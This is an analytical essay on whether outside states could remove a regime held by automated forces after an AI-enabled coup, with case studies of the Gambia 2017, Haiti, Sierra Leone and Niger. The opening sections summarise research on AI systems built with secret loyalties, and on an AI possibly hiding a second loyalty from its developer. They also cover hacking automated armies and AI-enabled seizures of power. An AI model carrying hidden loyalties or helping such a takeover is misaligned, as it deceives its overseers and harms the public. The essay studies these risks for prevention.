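# Foreign military intervention against a small regime ruled by automated forces, and whether automated defences would deter it

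## What is a regime ruled by automated forces, and what could other states do to it?

A regime ruled by automated forces would be a government in which one person or a handful of people held all power and kept it with machines instead of soldiers and police. An automated force consists of armed drones, robots, sensors and software that fight or police with few or no human members. The regime counts as small because its rulers would need few human helpers, whatever the size of the country.

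No such regime has existed. The idea comes from researchers who study how advanced AI might affect politics, and they mostly ask how a small group could seize a state and how a country could prevent it. But if a group succeeded, other governments, which may have advanced AI of their own, would have to decide whether to invade the country, bomb it, threaten it or leave it alone. The ruler would hope that the automated forces deterred them from intervening.

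### Why rulers have needed other people

The closest historical parallel to a regime ruled by automated forces is the personalist regime, a dictatorship in which one leader, rather than a party or army, controls decisions and appointments. Even that leader needs other people to fight and collect taxes. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), note that dictators rely on a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that dissatisfied supporters can abandon or overthrow their leader. When soldiers, officers or officials stop obeying the ruler or change sides, it is called defection. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), extend the argument beyond the army. They argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without human participation, and that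 even the most abhorrent systems of the past eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs.

This dependence is most acute in a coup. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, explained why in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to kill their own countrymen, and they want to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. A plotter tries to influence those guesses. He may capture the radio station, announce that the senior generals support him, and occupy a few important buildings, so that the lack of opposition seems to confirm his claim. Or he may call the commanders into one room and tell them that they have all agreed, and nobody objects. A minority of the army can win this way even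 when most of the rest would have preferred the old government, because it is dangerous for them to tell each other what they think.

The rest of society then has to cooperate. Davidson mentions officers in Ghana who took power and later handed it back because discontent was so widespread.

Foreign governments can also put pressure on the people a ruler depends on. When they threaten to invade, as they did before the Gambia's ruler left in 2017, the generals are in danger as well as the president, and they may decide not to risk their lives for him.

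### How AI could remove the dependence

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a ruler could do without many human supporters. It defines an AI-enabled coup as a seizure of state power in which AI does work that once needed those supporters. The coup may be sudden, like a military coup, or gradual, as when an elected leader weakens the courts and the legislature until nothing checks his power. The paper identifies three risk factors.

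- **Singular loyalty.** A state or company openly builds its AI systems to obey one person. An army might replace soldiers with robots while the head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that the robots follow his orders, and nobody settles what they should do when his orders break the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** AI systems appear to serve an institution while they advance the interests of someone else, most probably an executive of the company that made them. One compromised generation of AI could build the same loyalty into the next, until such systems reach the armed forces.
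- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading or hacking.

These imply four ways to take control of an army of machines. A leader could command robots that the state had built to obey him, or their developer could use a loyalty it had secretly built into them. A group with superior hacking tools could break into the machines and take them over. Or a company with enough factories and robots could build a new force quickly and in secret, which is the only route that works if the state's own army has not yet automated. None of the four requires control of the whole army. Afterwards, the new ruler can replace even his closest allies with loyal AI, and strikes put little pressure on him when machines can do the strikers' jobs.

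How the ruler took power matters to a foreign government, although the report does not discuss this. A ruler who hacked his way in may start with a damaged army, since the report predicts that such an attacker would disable some systems and seize others. It also warns that if one company's AI designs most of a country's military systems, many of them may share the same weaknesses. The report discusses this as an opening for plotters at home, but a foreign intelligence service could exploit the same weaknesses after the coup.

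"AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, explicitly assumes AI well beyond what existed at the time. It describes systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when such AI will arrive, but notes that many researchers and industry leaders think it plausible within five or ten years. Co-author Tom Davidson said in an AXRP interview that the idea of robots replacing soldiers one for one is a simplification. A real automated military would combine hundreds of AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, he said, and a company might find it very hard to make sure it controlled them all. A head of state who gives the orders openly would have an easier time, but would still have to keep all the systems working.

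### What other states could do

Outsiders have some options that do not involve force. Filan suggested that AI companies could refuse to sell to countries where a coup looked likely. Davidson thought governments might withhold the most powerful systems from their adversaries anyway. He feared this would work only for a while, because China would eventually develop its own systems and sell them to autocracies that wanted them.

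Military intervention means the use or threat of armed force by outside states to change who rules a country or how it is ruled. In the mildest form, outside states mass troops near the border and set a deadline. They often add a blockade, stopping ships and aircraft from going in or out. An automated army needs no food or pay, but it does need electricity, batteries, chips and spare parts, and few countries make all of these themselves. How quickly a blockade would weaken the army depends on what the ruler had stockpiled.

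The next option is to strike targets from a distance with aircraft, missiles or drones, without trying to hold ground. Strikes on a human army would hit targets such as barracks, depots and air defences. Strikes on a regime that runs on AI could also hit the data centres that house the AI, along with their power supply and communications. Whether this would disarm the regime depends partly on how its systems are built. A drone that carries its own software can keep flying after the data centre is destroyed, but a nationwide surveillance system that needs central computing would probably stop working.

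A raid attempts decapitation, the capture or killing of a ruler to end or change a regime. A government of one person looks like an ideal target for this, but another person or an automated system may inherit command of the machines.

Invasion followed by occupation is the most demanding option. The attackers have to defeat the regime's forces, take the territory and then police it until a new government can govern without their help. Policing has traditionally taken many soldiers. An occupier with robots might need far fewer, but the country would then still be under the control of an automated force, now a foreign one, at least for a while.

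Hacking can accompany or replace any of the steps on this scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that a cyber-attack on an automated army would be especially attractive to a country's enemies, since it could let them take control of the army as well as disable it. Taking control this way is the closest equivalent to getting human soldiers to defect.

Two things could change the calculation for all of these options. The first is a patron, an outside state that protects the regime with troops, arms or threats, because attacking the regime then risks a war with the patron. The second is an expectation that the regime will grow stronger, which may lead outsiders to prefer a preventive war, meaning an attack before that happens. The ruler could promise never to threaten anyone, but outsiders would have little reason to trust a promise they could not enforce once the regime was stronger. Theorists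 call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it later.

Davidson argues that a country might become more bellicose and pursue its interests more effectively under a dictator with total power, which gives other states some reason to worry. Where power is spread out, some influential groups favour trade and feel attached to particular allies, and competition between companies keeps the price of AI down for foreign buyers. A dictator with total power could override these groups and companies. Davidson was discussing the United States, so his argument applies somewhat less when a dictator seizes a weak country.

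### Denial, punishment and compellence

Deterrence means discouraging someone from doing something, in this case attacking. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. A heavy bicycle lock deters a thief this way if he expects the owner to return before he can saw through it. Deterrence by punishment leaves the attack possible but threatens harm in return. A parking fine doesn't physically stop anyone from parking in the wrong place, but most drivers take the fine into account.

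Compellence uses threats to make someone do something, such as leave office, rather than refrain from acting. For example, a landlord might tell a tenant to pay overdue rent by Friday or face eviction. The tenant has to act by a deadline, and everyone will know that he gave in.

Automated defences deter mostly by denial, which means convincing an invader that the landing will fail or that the losses will outweigh the gains, for example with swarms of drones over the beaches and the capital. The factories that make the drones could also make long-range weapons for use against the attackers' own cities, which would be deterrence by punishment. A threat of punishment works only if people believe it, and a ruler may well hold back from carrying it out if doing so would bring about his own destruction. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country might use AI to make an irrevocable and credible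 commitment to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if the retaliation also hurt the country itself.

The regime can also threaten other states. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar suggests that permanently binding commitments might let a state extort others into recognising its regime for good. That would be compellence by the ruler. Outsiders who tell the ruler to leave are also attempting compellence, and he will rely on deterrence to resist them.

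### Machines on both sides

The ruler's strongest advantage is that an automated force cannot desert. Attackers lose their easiest way of winning, which is to make a threat that would scatter a human army. They have to destroy the machines, seize control of them, or reach the person who commands them.

The claim holds only while the machines stay loyal, and they might not if they are hacked or have goals of their own. Filan suggested to Davidson that a company that had hidden a loyalty in an AI should worry that the AI was hiding another loyalty from the company. Davidson was unconvinced, because the company could hold some tests out of training and use them to check the AI. If Filan is right, a cautious plotter might never start, but a reckless one might end up with an army that obeys nobody, which would be a worse problem for neighbouring states than a dictator.

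But the attackers may have machines too. Filan asked why, if someone uses powerful AI to do something terrible, other people do not use powerful AI to stop him. One answer given in the conversation was that the plotter may have much better AI than anyone else. Another was that he may control the loyalties of machines on which nobody else can install their own software. Both advantages work well against opponents inside the country, who have to act through institutions and equipment that the ruler already holds, but much less well against a foreign state, which has its own factories, its own AI and an army that the ruler never had the chance to program. Unless the ruler's lead in AI extends over foreign governments too, much of the advantage that won him the coup would not help him against them.

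An automated attacker would also put fewer of its own soldiers at risk, which could weaken one of the usual reasons for staying out. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a drone swarm currently costs much less to build and operate than to defend against, so drones may favour offence. But the defender can also send cheap swarms against troop ships and columns of vehicles that have to cross open ground, so it is not obvious which side gains more.

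### How little has been written

Hardly anyone has studied what foreign states would do about an AI-enabled coup. The 80,000 Hours profile counts only a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, working on AI-driven concentration of power, and in September 2025 it identified only one public round of grants, worth $4 million. Hadshar wrote the profile and co-wrote the Forethought report, and MacAskill and Davidson are colleagues at Forethought, so where they agree, their views are better treated as one school of thought than as several independent judgements.

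In the main text and appendix of the Forethought report, other countries appear chiefly as safeguards before a coup. The report proposes that AI projects share information with allied countries where possible, and that allied nations ideally help oversee any single national AI project. It also mentions international agreements on AI development, modelled on the wartime Quebec Agreement. After a coup, other countries appear as possible victims, and the report warns that whoever seized the country at the frontier of AI could go on to control the rest of the world. In one of its invented scenarios, the head of a US government AI project surrounds the White House with robots just as the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power. The scenario ends when the project head declares himself head of state, and the foreign power isn't mentioned again.

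The paper's appendix suggests a rule, labelled speculative, that bears more directly on intervention. Under it, fully autonomous weapons would never fire on a country's own citizens, and could operate only abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and AI systems. This would make it harder for a ruler to crush a revolt with robots, but it would not protect an outside army that came to remove him, because the rule allows the weapons to be used against invaders.

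On this subject, Hadshar's profile adds only that a single global hegemon would face no external threats. This implies that any lesser regime would still face some, but she does not say how much they would matter.

Davidson comes closest to the question in the AXRP interview. He considers countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, to be at very large risk, and says that avoiding it sometimes feels a bit hopeless. He says one can imagine one country intervening in another's affairs, but that is "not something I really feel excited about pushing towards", and he does not explain why. He would rather encourage people who still hold some power inside those societies to get ahead of the head of state. He later says that a dictator in a weaker country might entrench himself permanently by making a deal with a country like the United States. The dictator would then have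 the support of the state best able to remove him.

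## Why did the threat of invasion remove the Gambia's ruler in 2017?

In January 2017, states from the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), then a 15-member regional bloc, surrounded the Gambia with troops and told its ruler, Yahya Jammeh, to leave. He left the country within three days of the first deadline, and his army never fought. Jammeh depended on soldiers, not an automated force, and the crisis left an unusually public record of how those soldiers behaved when a foreign army arrived at the border.

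### From concession to exile

Jammeh took power in a bloodless coup in 1994 and once told the BBC that he would rule for a billion years if Allah willed it. A truth commission later estimated that the state killed between 240 and 250 people under him, according to Africanews' *Gambie : Sanna Manjang, ex-chef des "Junglers" de Jammeh, jugé pour désertion* (2026).

On 1 December 2016 Jammeh unexpectedly lost an election to the opposition candidate, Adama Barrow. *ECOWAS and the Restoration of Democracy in The Gambia* (Hartmann 2017) gives Barrow 43.3 per cent of the vote and Jammeh 39.6 per cent. Jammeh conceded on television the next day. On 5 December the electoral commission corrected its count, which lowered every candidate's total but left Barrow the winner. Two days later, a leading member of Barrow's coalition told the *Guardian* that the new government would stop Jammeh from leaving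 the country and prosecute him within a year. On 9 December Jammeh rejected the result and demanded a new election. He cited irregularities in the count, but Hartmann notes that many observers think the talk of prosecution changed his mind.

Soldiers appeared on the streets of Banjul, the capital, and on 13 December they occupied the electoral commission. The same day a delegation that included the presidents of Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone flew in to reason with Jammeh. He refused to give way and turned down an offer of asylum, according to *In Defense of Democracy*, a brief from the South African conflict-resolution organisation ACCORD. On 17 December ECOWAS leaders promised to take "all necessary measures" to enforce the result and put troops on alert. They also required their mediators to secure Barrow's inauguration on 19 January, and never offered power-sharing, the usual compromise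 after disputed African elections.

Jammeh rejected asylum again on 13 January. The African Union said it would stop recognising him as president on 19 January. He declared a state of emergency, and parliament voted to extend his term by three months. On 18 January troops moved towards the border, Nigerian forces helped impose a naval blockade, and Senegal's army said the ultimatum would take effect at midnight.

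Barrow had fled to Senegal in fear for his life. On the afternoon of 19 January he took the oath of office in the Gambian embassy in Dakar. About two hours later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2337, which endorsed the decision to recognise him. Troops crossed the border soon afterwards, but stopped that night so that the presidents of Guinea and Mauritania could try once more to persuade Jammeh to leave. ECOWAS extended its deadline to noon on the 20th and then to 4 p.m. Jammeh gave in, and on 21 January he flew out with the Guinean president and went on to Equatorial Guinea.

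### Numbers and geography

ECOWAS said its operation had 7,000 troops, backed by tanks and warplanes, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Times. Estimates of the Gambian army ranged from 800 to 2,500 soldiers, so the ECOWAS force outnumbered it by roughly three to nine to one. Paul D. Williams, a scholar of international affairs at George Washington University, writes in The Global Observatory's *A New African Model of Coercion?* (2017) that about 350 Gambian soldiers were abroad on UN peacekeeping missions. By his account, ECOWAS worried less about the army than about the presidential guard, mercenaries and other armed groups, which outsiders knew little about.

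Some of Jammeh's irregular allies may have fought. Hartmann mentions sporadic clashes on 19 January between Senegalese troops and rebels from Casamance, a region of southern Senegal whose insurgents Jammeh had long supported.

The operation was easy to mount because Senegal surrounds the Gambia on every side except the coast. It needed no long airlift, and troops could enter from several directions at once. Jammeh's estate was one kilometre from the border. Africa Center's *Lessons from Gambia on Effective Regional Security Cooperation* adds that ECOWAS forces trained together regularly, that planning for an intervention had begun after earlier flows of refugees, and that the contributing countries paid their own costs, so they did not have to wait for donors.

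The figure of 7,000 troops comes from ECOWAS and covers the whole operation. Only part of the force crossed the border on 19 January, and it stopped within hours, so nobody found out how many casualties the governments of Senegal and Nigeria would have accepted to reach Banjul.

### The general who changed his mind

Ousman Badjie, the chief of the Gambian defence staff, changed sides three times in about seven weeks. Soon after the election, according to Barrow's spokesman, he declared his allegiance to Barrow. When Jammeh decided to stay in office, Badjie supported him again. DW's *Gambia army chief backs controversial president* (2017) reported that a pro-government newspaper published his assurance of the army's "unflinching loyalty and support" on 4 January.

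Two weeks later, with foreign troops massing and the ultimatum due to expire within hours, the army chief had dinner in a tourist district near the capital and told people there that he would not order his men to resist. "I am not going to involve my soldiers in a stupid fight," he said, according to eyewitnesses who spoke to AFP (*Gambia army chief says troops will not fight intervention*, 2017). He put up his hands to show how his soldiers would greet the Senegalese troops. On 20 January he told Reuters that he recognised Barrow as commander-in-chief and would welcome the foreign soldiers with flowers and a cup of tea.

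ECOWAS publicly threatened force on 17 December, but Badjie was still professing loyalty to Jammeh eighteen days later, so a verbal threat was not enough. By 18 January, the troops had arrived and Jammeh's legal term was about to end. The Security Council vote cannot have prompted Badjie's first refusal to fight, because it came a day later. Badjie said that the dispute was political and that he loved his men. His record suggests another reason, that he tended to side with whoever seemed likely to win.

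Civilians were leaving too. Half of Jammeh's ministers had resigned by 19 January, and that evening he dismissed the rest and promised a new government. Sanna Manjang, a former head of the Junglers, the paramilitary unit alleged to have been Jammeh's death squad, now faces trial before a military court for deserting in January 2017. His case is weak evidence of defection because, according to Africanews, prosecutors date the desertion to the time when Jammeh was giving up power. Manjang may have been fleeing the next government.

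Badjie's refusal did not remove Jammeh by itself. Jammeh held out for two more days and agreed to go only when foreign troops were inside the country and mediators had put together terms he would accept.

### A president sworn in abroad

Unlike most invasions, the intervention had a replacement ruler, Barrow, whom nearly every government already recognised. Jammeh had contributed to this by conceding the election on television, which made it very hard to argue later that the result was in doubt. Williams calls the concession a significant error.

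The legal basis for the threat was weaker than the political one. The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force, and its Article 53 forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation. A 2001 ECOWAS protocol declared "zero tolerance" for power obtained by unconstitutional means and allowed the bloc to impose sanctions or intervene in other ways. Hartmann concludes that these rules bound the Gambia and gave ECOWAS a clear mandate, but Williams thinks it unlikely that any African treaty overrides Article 53, and says that the threats ECOWAS and the African Union made in December could count as illegal.

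The Security Council did not explicitly authorise force. Senegal's first draft of the resolution contained "all necessary measures", the phrase the UN uses for military force. The sponsors dropped it after members including Russia, Egypt and Bolivia objected, according to iNFOnews' *UN adopts resolution backing Gambia’s new President Barrow*. The adopted text, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2337* (2017), supports ECOWAS in enforcing the election result "by political means first". In the meeting's record, the UN Security Council's *Peace consolidation in West Africa* (2017), Uruguay, Bolivia and Egypt each explain that their votes did not authorise force. The Africa Center says the Council authorised the intervention, but the record contradicts this.

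The remaining legal argument was consent, since a government can invite foreign troops in. Senegal's ambassador told the Council that Barrow had appealed that day to ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN for help. But Barrow had never governed, and Williams knew of no case in which foreign forces had installed an elected president who had not yet held office for any significant time. The earlier cases he cites, such as Haiti and Sierra Leone, involved restoring presidents ousted by coups. This use of consent was therefore new, and lawyers could dispute it.

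The doubts stopped nobody, because the region was united. Williams gives several reasons for this unity. Other West African leaders disliked Jammeh, Senegal resented his help for the Casamance rebels, and most of the region's presidents had won real elections, so they could condemn him without inviting the same criticism. Völkerrechtsblog's *Collectively enforcing the results of democratic elections in Africa* (2017) quotes the UN Secretary-General as saying that the Security Council could act because ECOWAS and the African Union were united. Jammeh also had no neighbour or powerful state outside Africa prepared to defend him, which Hartmann counts among the main reasons for the outcome.

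Recognition of Barrow as president also affected the army directly. Resolution 2337 stresses the duty of the Gambian security forces to place themselves at the disposal of the elected authorities. Once Barrow had taken the oath, a soldier who disobeyed Jammeh could say that he was obeying his president, whereas on 18 January he would have been refusing his president's orders.

### The exile deal

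Jammeh obtained generous terms. The *Joint Declaration* of ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations, dated 21 January, commits them to work with the new government to guarantee his safety and dignity, protect his family, officials and supporters, and prevent the seizure of his lawful property. It describes his departure as temporary and promises that he may return whenever he chooses. ECOWAS would also halt its military operations. Hartmann reports that Jammeh took belongings worth 11.4 million dollars with him, including a fleet of luxury cars, and that the opposition said the treasury was practically empty.

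The most important question for a ruler in Jammeh's position was whether courts could try him, and the declaration mentions neither prosecution nor amnesty. Bloomberg's *West Africa to Ensure Jammeh Keeps Assets, Won’t Be Sanctioned* nevertheless reported at the time that he would not face prosecution.

People still disagree about what Jammeh received for leaving. In January 2025, still in exile, he announced that he was taking back the leadership of his party (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Gambie : Yahya Jammeh prévoit son retour malgré les accusations*, 2025). Later that year he told supporters by WhatsApp that he would come home in November and that nobody could stop him. He cited a separate memorandum that he says he signed in 2017 with representatives of Barrow's coalition and the UN. *The Gambia faces reckoning as exiled former president Jammeh vows November return* (Bojang, 2025) found that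 neither ECOWAS nor the UN had confirmed or denied that this memorandum exists. A former ECOWAS consultant told Bojang that there had been a political understanding to get Jammeh out peacefully, but no legal guarantee that he could return. The Point (2026), a Gambian newspaper, also maintains that nobody signed a concrete agreement on his return.

In December 2025, the ECOWAS heads of state expressed grave concern about Jammeh's statements and said that they breached the conditions of his asylum. They added that the 2017 declaration did not absolve him of accountability for human rights violations, according to Johnbosco Agbakwuru, who covered the summit for the Nigerian newspaper *Vanguard*. Jammeh has not returned to the Gambia. taz's *Wahlkampf in Gambia* (2026) reports that he still lives in Equatorial Guinea, which refuses to extradite him, and that his old party now supports Barrow's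 campaign for a third term.

The deal worked in that Jammeh left and has stayed away. But the organisations that offered it have since interpreted it narrowly, and the next ruler to receive such an offer can look up what happened to him. This reverses the usual commitment problem, because the ruler is the one who cannot enforce a promise.

### Which causes did the work

Scholars agree that the threat of force was necessary. Hartmann writes that the regime accepted defeat only when an invasion became credible. He attributes the success to a legal mandate, a Gambian army small enough for ECOWAS to handle, Jammeh's lack of allies, and a credible commitment by Nigeria and Senegal. Williams gives some of the same reasons and adds the protests and advocacy that kept the Gambia in the news, the early recognition of Barrow, the country's geography, and the lenient exit offered to Jammeh. Practitioners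 put more weight on diplomacy. ACCORD credits mediation with force held in reserve, and stresses that ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN all gave Jammeh the same message. *Intervention in The Gambia may prove unique* (2017), a briefing published two days after he left, attributes his departure to the military intervention, last-minute diplomacy, and purported financial and security guarantees.

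Hartmann includes Badjie's switch among the pressures of the final days, but neither Hartmann nor Williams lists the army's defection as a separate cause. Williams comes close to dismissing it, remarking that even a loyal army would have been small. On this view ECOWAS would have won anyway, and Badjie's switch only made the victory quicker and easier.

Defection probably deserves more weight. A president can refuse an ultimatum only if somebody is willing to resist on his behalf. Jammeh refused asylum at least twice while his army chief, Badjie, supported him, and accepted it after Badjie said publicly that he wouldn't fight. The foreign troops had their effect partly by changing what Badjie and other Gambian officers expected to happen, which changed how the officers behaved and therefore what Jammeh could hope for.

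As in the coups that Naunihal Singh studied, each soldier has to guess what the others will do, and an ultimatum from outside makes them more likely to expect the others to give up. It makes the ruler's defeat look likely and gives everyone the same date to decide by, while a recognised successor gives the doubters someone to join. An officer who thinks his colleagues are about to give up has little reason to die for the president, and once he says so, his colleagues have even less. An ECOWAS force that might have needed a week to defeat a determined army could therefore make a hesitant one give up without attacking it.

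This reading rests on the sequence of events, which cannot exclude other explanations. Hartmann and Williams both wrote within about two months of the exile, and Jammeh's final reasons for leaving can only be inferred. He may have decided that he would lose whatever Badjie did. Or the offer may have been better on 20 January than a week earlier, once it covered his property and his followers.

The army did not change sides as a whole. ACCORD described it afterwards as polarised between supporters of Jammeh and supporters of Barrow, and ECOWAS troops stayed on. In surveys cited by Birchinger, Jaw and colleagues (2023) in *“Siding with the People” or “Occupying Force”?*, the share of Gambians who wanted the force to leave rose from 28 per cent in 2018 to 78 per cent in 2021, although some people the researchers interviewed feared a coup if it left.

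### If Jammeh had commanded machines

Suppose that in January 2017 Jammeh had controlled the Gambia with an automated force that obeyed only him. What follows is inferred from the Gambian case.

Automated forces could not defect as soldiers can. There would be no commander like Badjie, and no newspaper letter or dinner by the beach from which outsiders could learn that the army was wavering. The ruler would still depend on some people. Ministers could resign, and the technicians who kept the machines running could walk away or sabotage them, but a ruler can watch a few dozen technicians far more closely than an army.

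Delay would also do less to weaken a ruler defended by automated forces. ECOWAS kept extending its deadline, and each extension did it little harm because Jammeh was losing support in the meantime. Automated forces have no morale to lose during negotiations, so delay would hurt the ruler only if the blockade outlasted his stockpiles.

If the ruler's forces were automated, the invaders' numerical advantage would be impossible to predict. They had that advantage in 2017 because the Gambia, with fewer than two million people, had a tiny army. A force of machines depends much more on money and suppliers than on population, so a small country could in principle field a large one. The Gambia, where tourism made up nearly a fifth of the economy, might not have been able to afford this, but a ruler with better AI or a generous foreign backer might.

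The country's position would still favour ECOWAS, because Senegal surrounds it on land and its coast is open to a blockade. But the short distances would also help the defenders, whose cheap drones could easily reach Senegalese towns and an army gathering a few kilometres from the border.

Barrow could still take the oath in Dakar and ask for help if he escaped, but thorough automated surveillance would make it harder to hide and cross the border as he did. The legal arguments for helping him would be the same. They might be stronger if the machines had overthrown a sitting president, because outsiders would then be restoring a head of state who had already governed, as in the precedents Williams cites. But a resolution that reminds soldiers of their duty would have no effect on drones, so Barrow could not use one to win over the regime's forces.

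The one exception is a force built to obey whoever lawfully holds the presidency. If the manufacturer had some way of verifying who that was, the oath in Dakar could have given Barrow command of the machines immediately. A ruler who planned to stay in power would try to remove any such feature before the election. Still, the possibility suggests that the company or foreign government that supplied the machines might be more worth persuading than the generals, because it could withhold updates, spare parts or access.

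The supplier of an automated army could also make a ruler harder to remove. Jammeh fell partly because no outside power cared to protect him, but the supplier's government might protect a ruler to preserve the commercial relationship.

Automated defences would leave regional unity formally intact but put it under more strain. The countries easily agreed on an operation that everyone expected to succeed against an army of perhaps a thousand, and the troops still halted within hours of crossing the border when there was a chance of talks. If the first column had met swarms of drones, Senegal would probably still have wanted Jammeh gone because of the conflict in Casamance and the 45,000 people, most of them children, who had crossed its border since the start of the year. Ghana, Mali and Togo would have been much less certain to stay in the operation.

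Outside powers could also still offer exile to a ruler defended by automated forces, and that offer may matter more than the threat when nobody around him can be frightened into leaving him. But Jammeh accepted exile only after he had run out of other choices. With an automated force between him and the border, he could have refused on 20 January as he had on the 13th, and ECOWAS would then have had to decide whether to fight.

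## How often do outside powers reverse a seizure of power by force?

Outside powers have reversed only a few seizures of power by force since 1950, usually against a small or divided opponent. The Gambia's neighbours removed Jammeh without a battle, but most people who seize a state never face a foreign army. Outside powers have also sent troops to keep rulers in office, sometimes much faster.

### The base rate

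The political scientists Powell and Thyne published a widely used list of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and have kept it up to date. On their data page, they define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt counts as a success if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days.

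By that standard about half of all attempts succeed. The manuscript *coups and regimes*, which tabulates the list, gives 245 successes in 491 attempts since 1950. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a separate registry at the University of Illinois that starts in 1945, counts 472 successful coups and 408 failed ones, a success rate of 54 per cent.

Neither set of totals separates out the coups that foreign troops undid. Some of these are among the failures, because plotters must hold power for at least seven days to count as successful. In 1964, for instance, French paratroopers restored the president of Gabon within about two days. Plotters who last the first week have been much safer. The clearest cases since the Cold War of foreign troops forcing out a junta that had lasted more than a week are Haiti in 1994 and Sierra Leone in 1998. A fuller search would find others, but even ten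 would be only about 4 per cent of the 245 successful coups.

The definition also leaves out rulers who already hold office and refuse to give it up, such as Jammeh. For the same reason, it would exclude an AI-enabled coup in which an elected president used an automated force against the courts and parliament. Political scientists call this kind of takeover by a sitting leader a self-coup, and foreign troops have reversed very few of them.

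Recent coups also give little reason to expect a foreign rescue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a guide for American officials, has an appendix of illustrative cases, nine of which describe soldiers taking power between 2013 and 2023 in countries including Egypt and Myanmar. Foreign troops reversed none of these takeovers. The cases are not a random sample, but they include most of the coups that caused an international crisis in those years.

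Outside powers usually imposed sanctions and then accepted the new government. In Gabon, the general who took power in 2023 won a presidential election two years later, and the United States lifted its restrictions on aid. Guinea's coup leader won an election in December 2025, after which ECOWAS and the African Union lifted their sanctions. After the Egyptian army removed an elected president in 2013, the United States avoided deciding whether a coup had taken place, because finding that one had would have legally required it to cut off aid.

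### Six seizures of power compared

The table covers the best-known reversals, apart from the Gambia's, and two recent seizures that outsiders left alone.

| Seizure of power | Time until outside force | Relative strength | What the seizing force did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, September 1991 | Just under 3 years | About 20,000 American troops against an army of some 7,000 | Gave in as the invasion began | Elected president returned |
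| Sierra Leone, May 1997 | About 8 months, after a failed Nigerian attack in the second week | A Nigerian-led force with aircraft and artillery against mutinous soldiers and rebels | Fought, then fled the capital | Elected president returned, but the civil war went on |
| Anjouan (Comoros), June 2007 | 9 months | More than 1,500 African Union and Comorian troops against a few hundred gendarmes | Put up little resistance | Island's ruler fled |
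| Niger, July 2023 | Never, though a threat came within days | Nigeria's army was much larger, but Mali and Burkina Faso backed the junta | United behind the junta | Junta still in power |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | None a year later | Never tested; the army is small | United enough to keep power | Junta still in power |
| Benin, December 2025 | Hours | One faction of the army against loyal units and Nigerian aircraft | Fought and lost | President stayed in office |

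In Haiti, three years of sanctions and negotiations failed to move the officers who had overthrown President Jean-Bertrand Aristide. A weak show of force also failed in October 1993, when an American ship carrying lightly armed military trainers turned back from Port-au-Prince because a small armed crowd was waiting at the dock. Eleven months later, former president Jimmy Carter, General Colin Powell and Senator Sam Nunn flew in to negotiate. With planes full of paratroopers already in the air, the officers accepted amnesty and exile. American troops landed the next day without a fight, and Aristide returned within a month.

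The junta in Sierra Leone was harder to frighten. Nigerian forces shelled the capital, Freetown, about a week after the coup but failed to dislodge it. In October 1997 the junta promised to hand back power within six months, but few people expected it to keep its word. The Nigerian-led West African force drove it out of Freetown in February 1998, and President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah returned in March. The intervention did not disarm the junta's soldiers and their rebel allies, who retreated into the countryside and attacked Freetown in January 1999, killing thousands of people.

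Anjouan is one of the three main islands of the Comoros, an Indian Ocean state. The island's president, Mohamed Bacar, held an election in June 2007 that the national government and the African Union refused to recognise. In March 2008 troops from Tanzania, Sudan and the national army landed and took the island in about a day. Bacar escaped by boat to Mayotte, a neighbouring island governed by France.

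The Council on Foreign Relations advises that reversing a coup requires quick, decisive action before the new rulers consolidate power. Haiti and Anjouan do not quite fit this advice. Both regimes had months or years to prepare, but they remained isolated and badly outmatched, and they collapsed almost as soon as a serious force arrived. Speed probably matters more when the plotters can use the time to find allies, as the junta in Niger did.

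### Niger, where the threat failed

On 26 July 2023 the presidential guard of Niger detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. The army's high command endorsed the coup the next day rather than resist it, saying that it wanted to avoid bloodshed within the armed forces. The guard's commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, proclaimed himself head of state on 28 July. France and the United States had well over 2,000 troops in the country between them, and neither used them to reverse the coup.

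ECOWAS responded much faster than it had in the Gambia. Within four days it had imposed severe sanctions and given the junta a week to reinstate Bazoum or face possible military action. Nigeria closed its border. The ultimatum expired on 6 August without military action. On 10 August ECOWAS leaders ordered the bloc's standby force to prepare to intervene, and about a week later its officials said they had chosen a date for the operation but did not disclose it. The force never intervened. On 24 February 2024 ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions, although Bazoum was still a prisoner.

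Several things held the bloc back. The juntas in Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war on themselves, so ECOWAS risked war with three states. Guinea's military government sided with the junta too. Four of the bloc's fifteen members were therefore under military rule and unwilling to help, whereas in 2017 the region had been united. Nigeria would have had to supply most of the troops, and its Senate urged President Bola Tinubu to look for other options. Niger has more than a hundred times the area of the Gambia, and an attack would have endangered Bazoum, whom the junta was holding.

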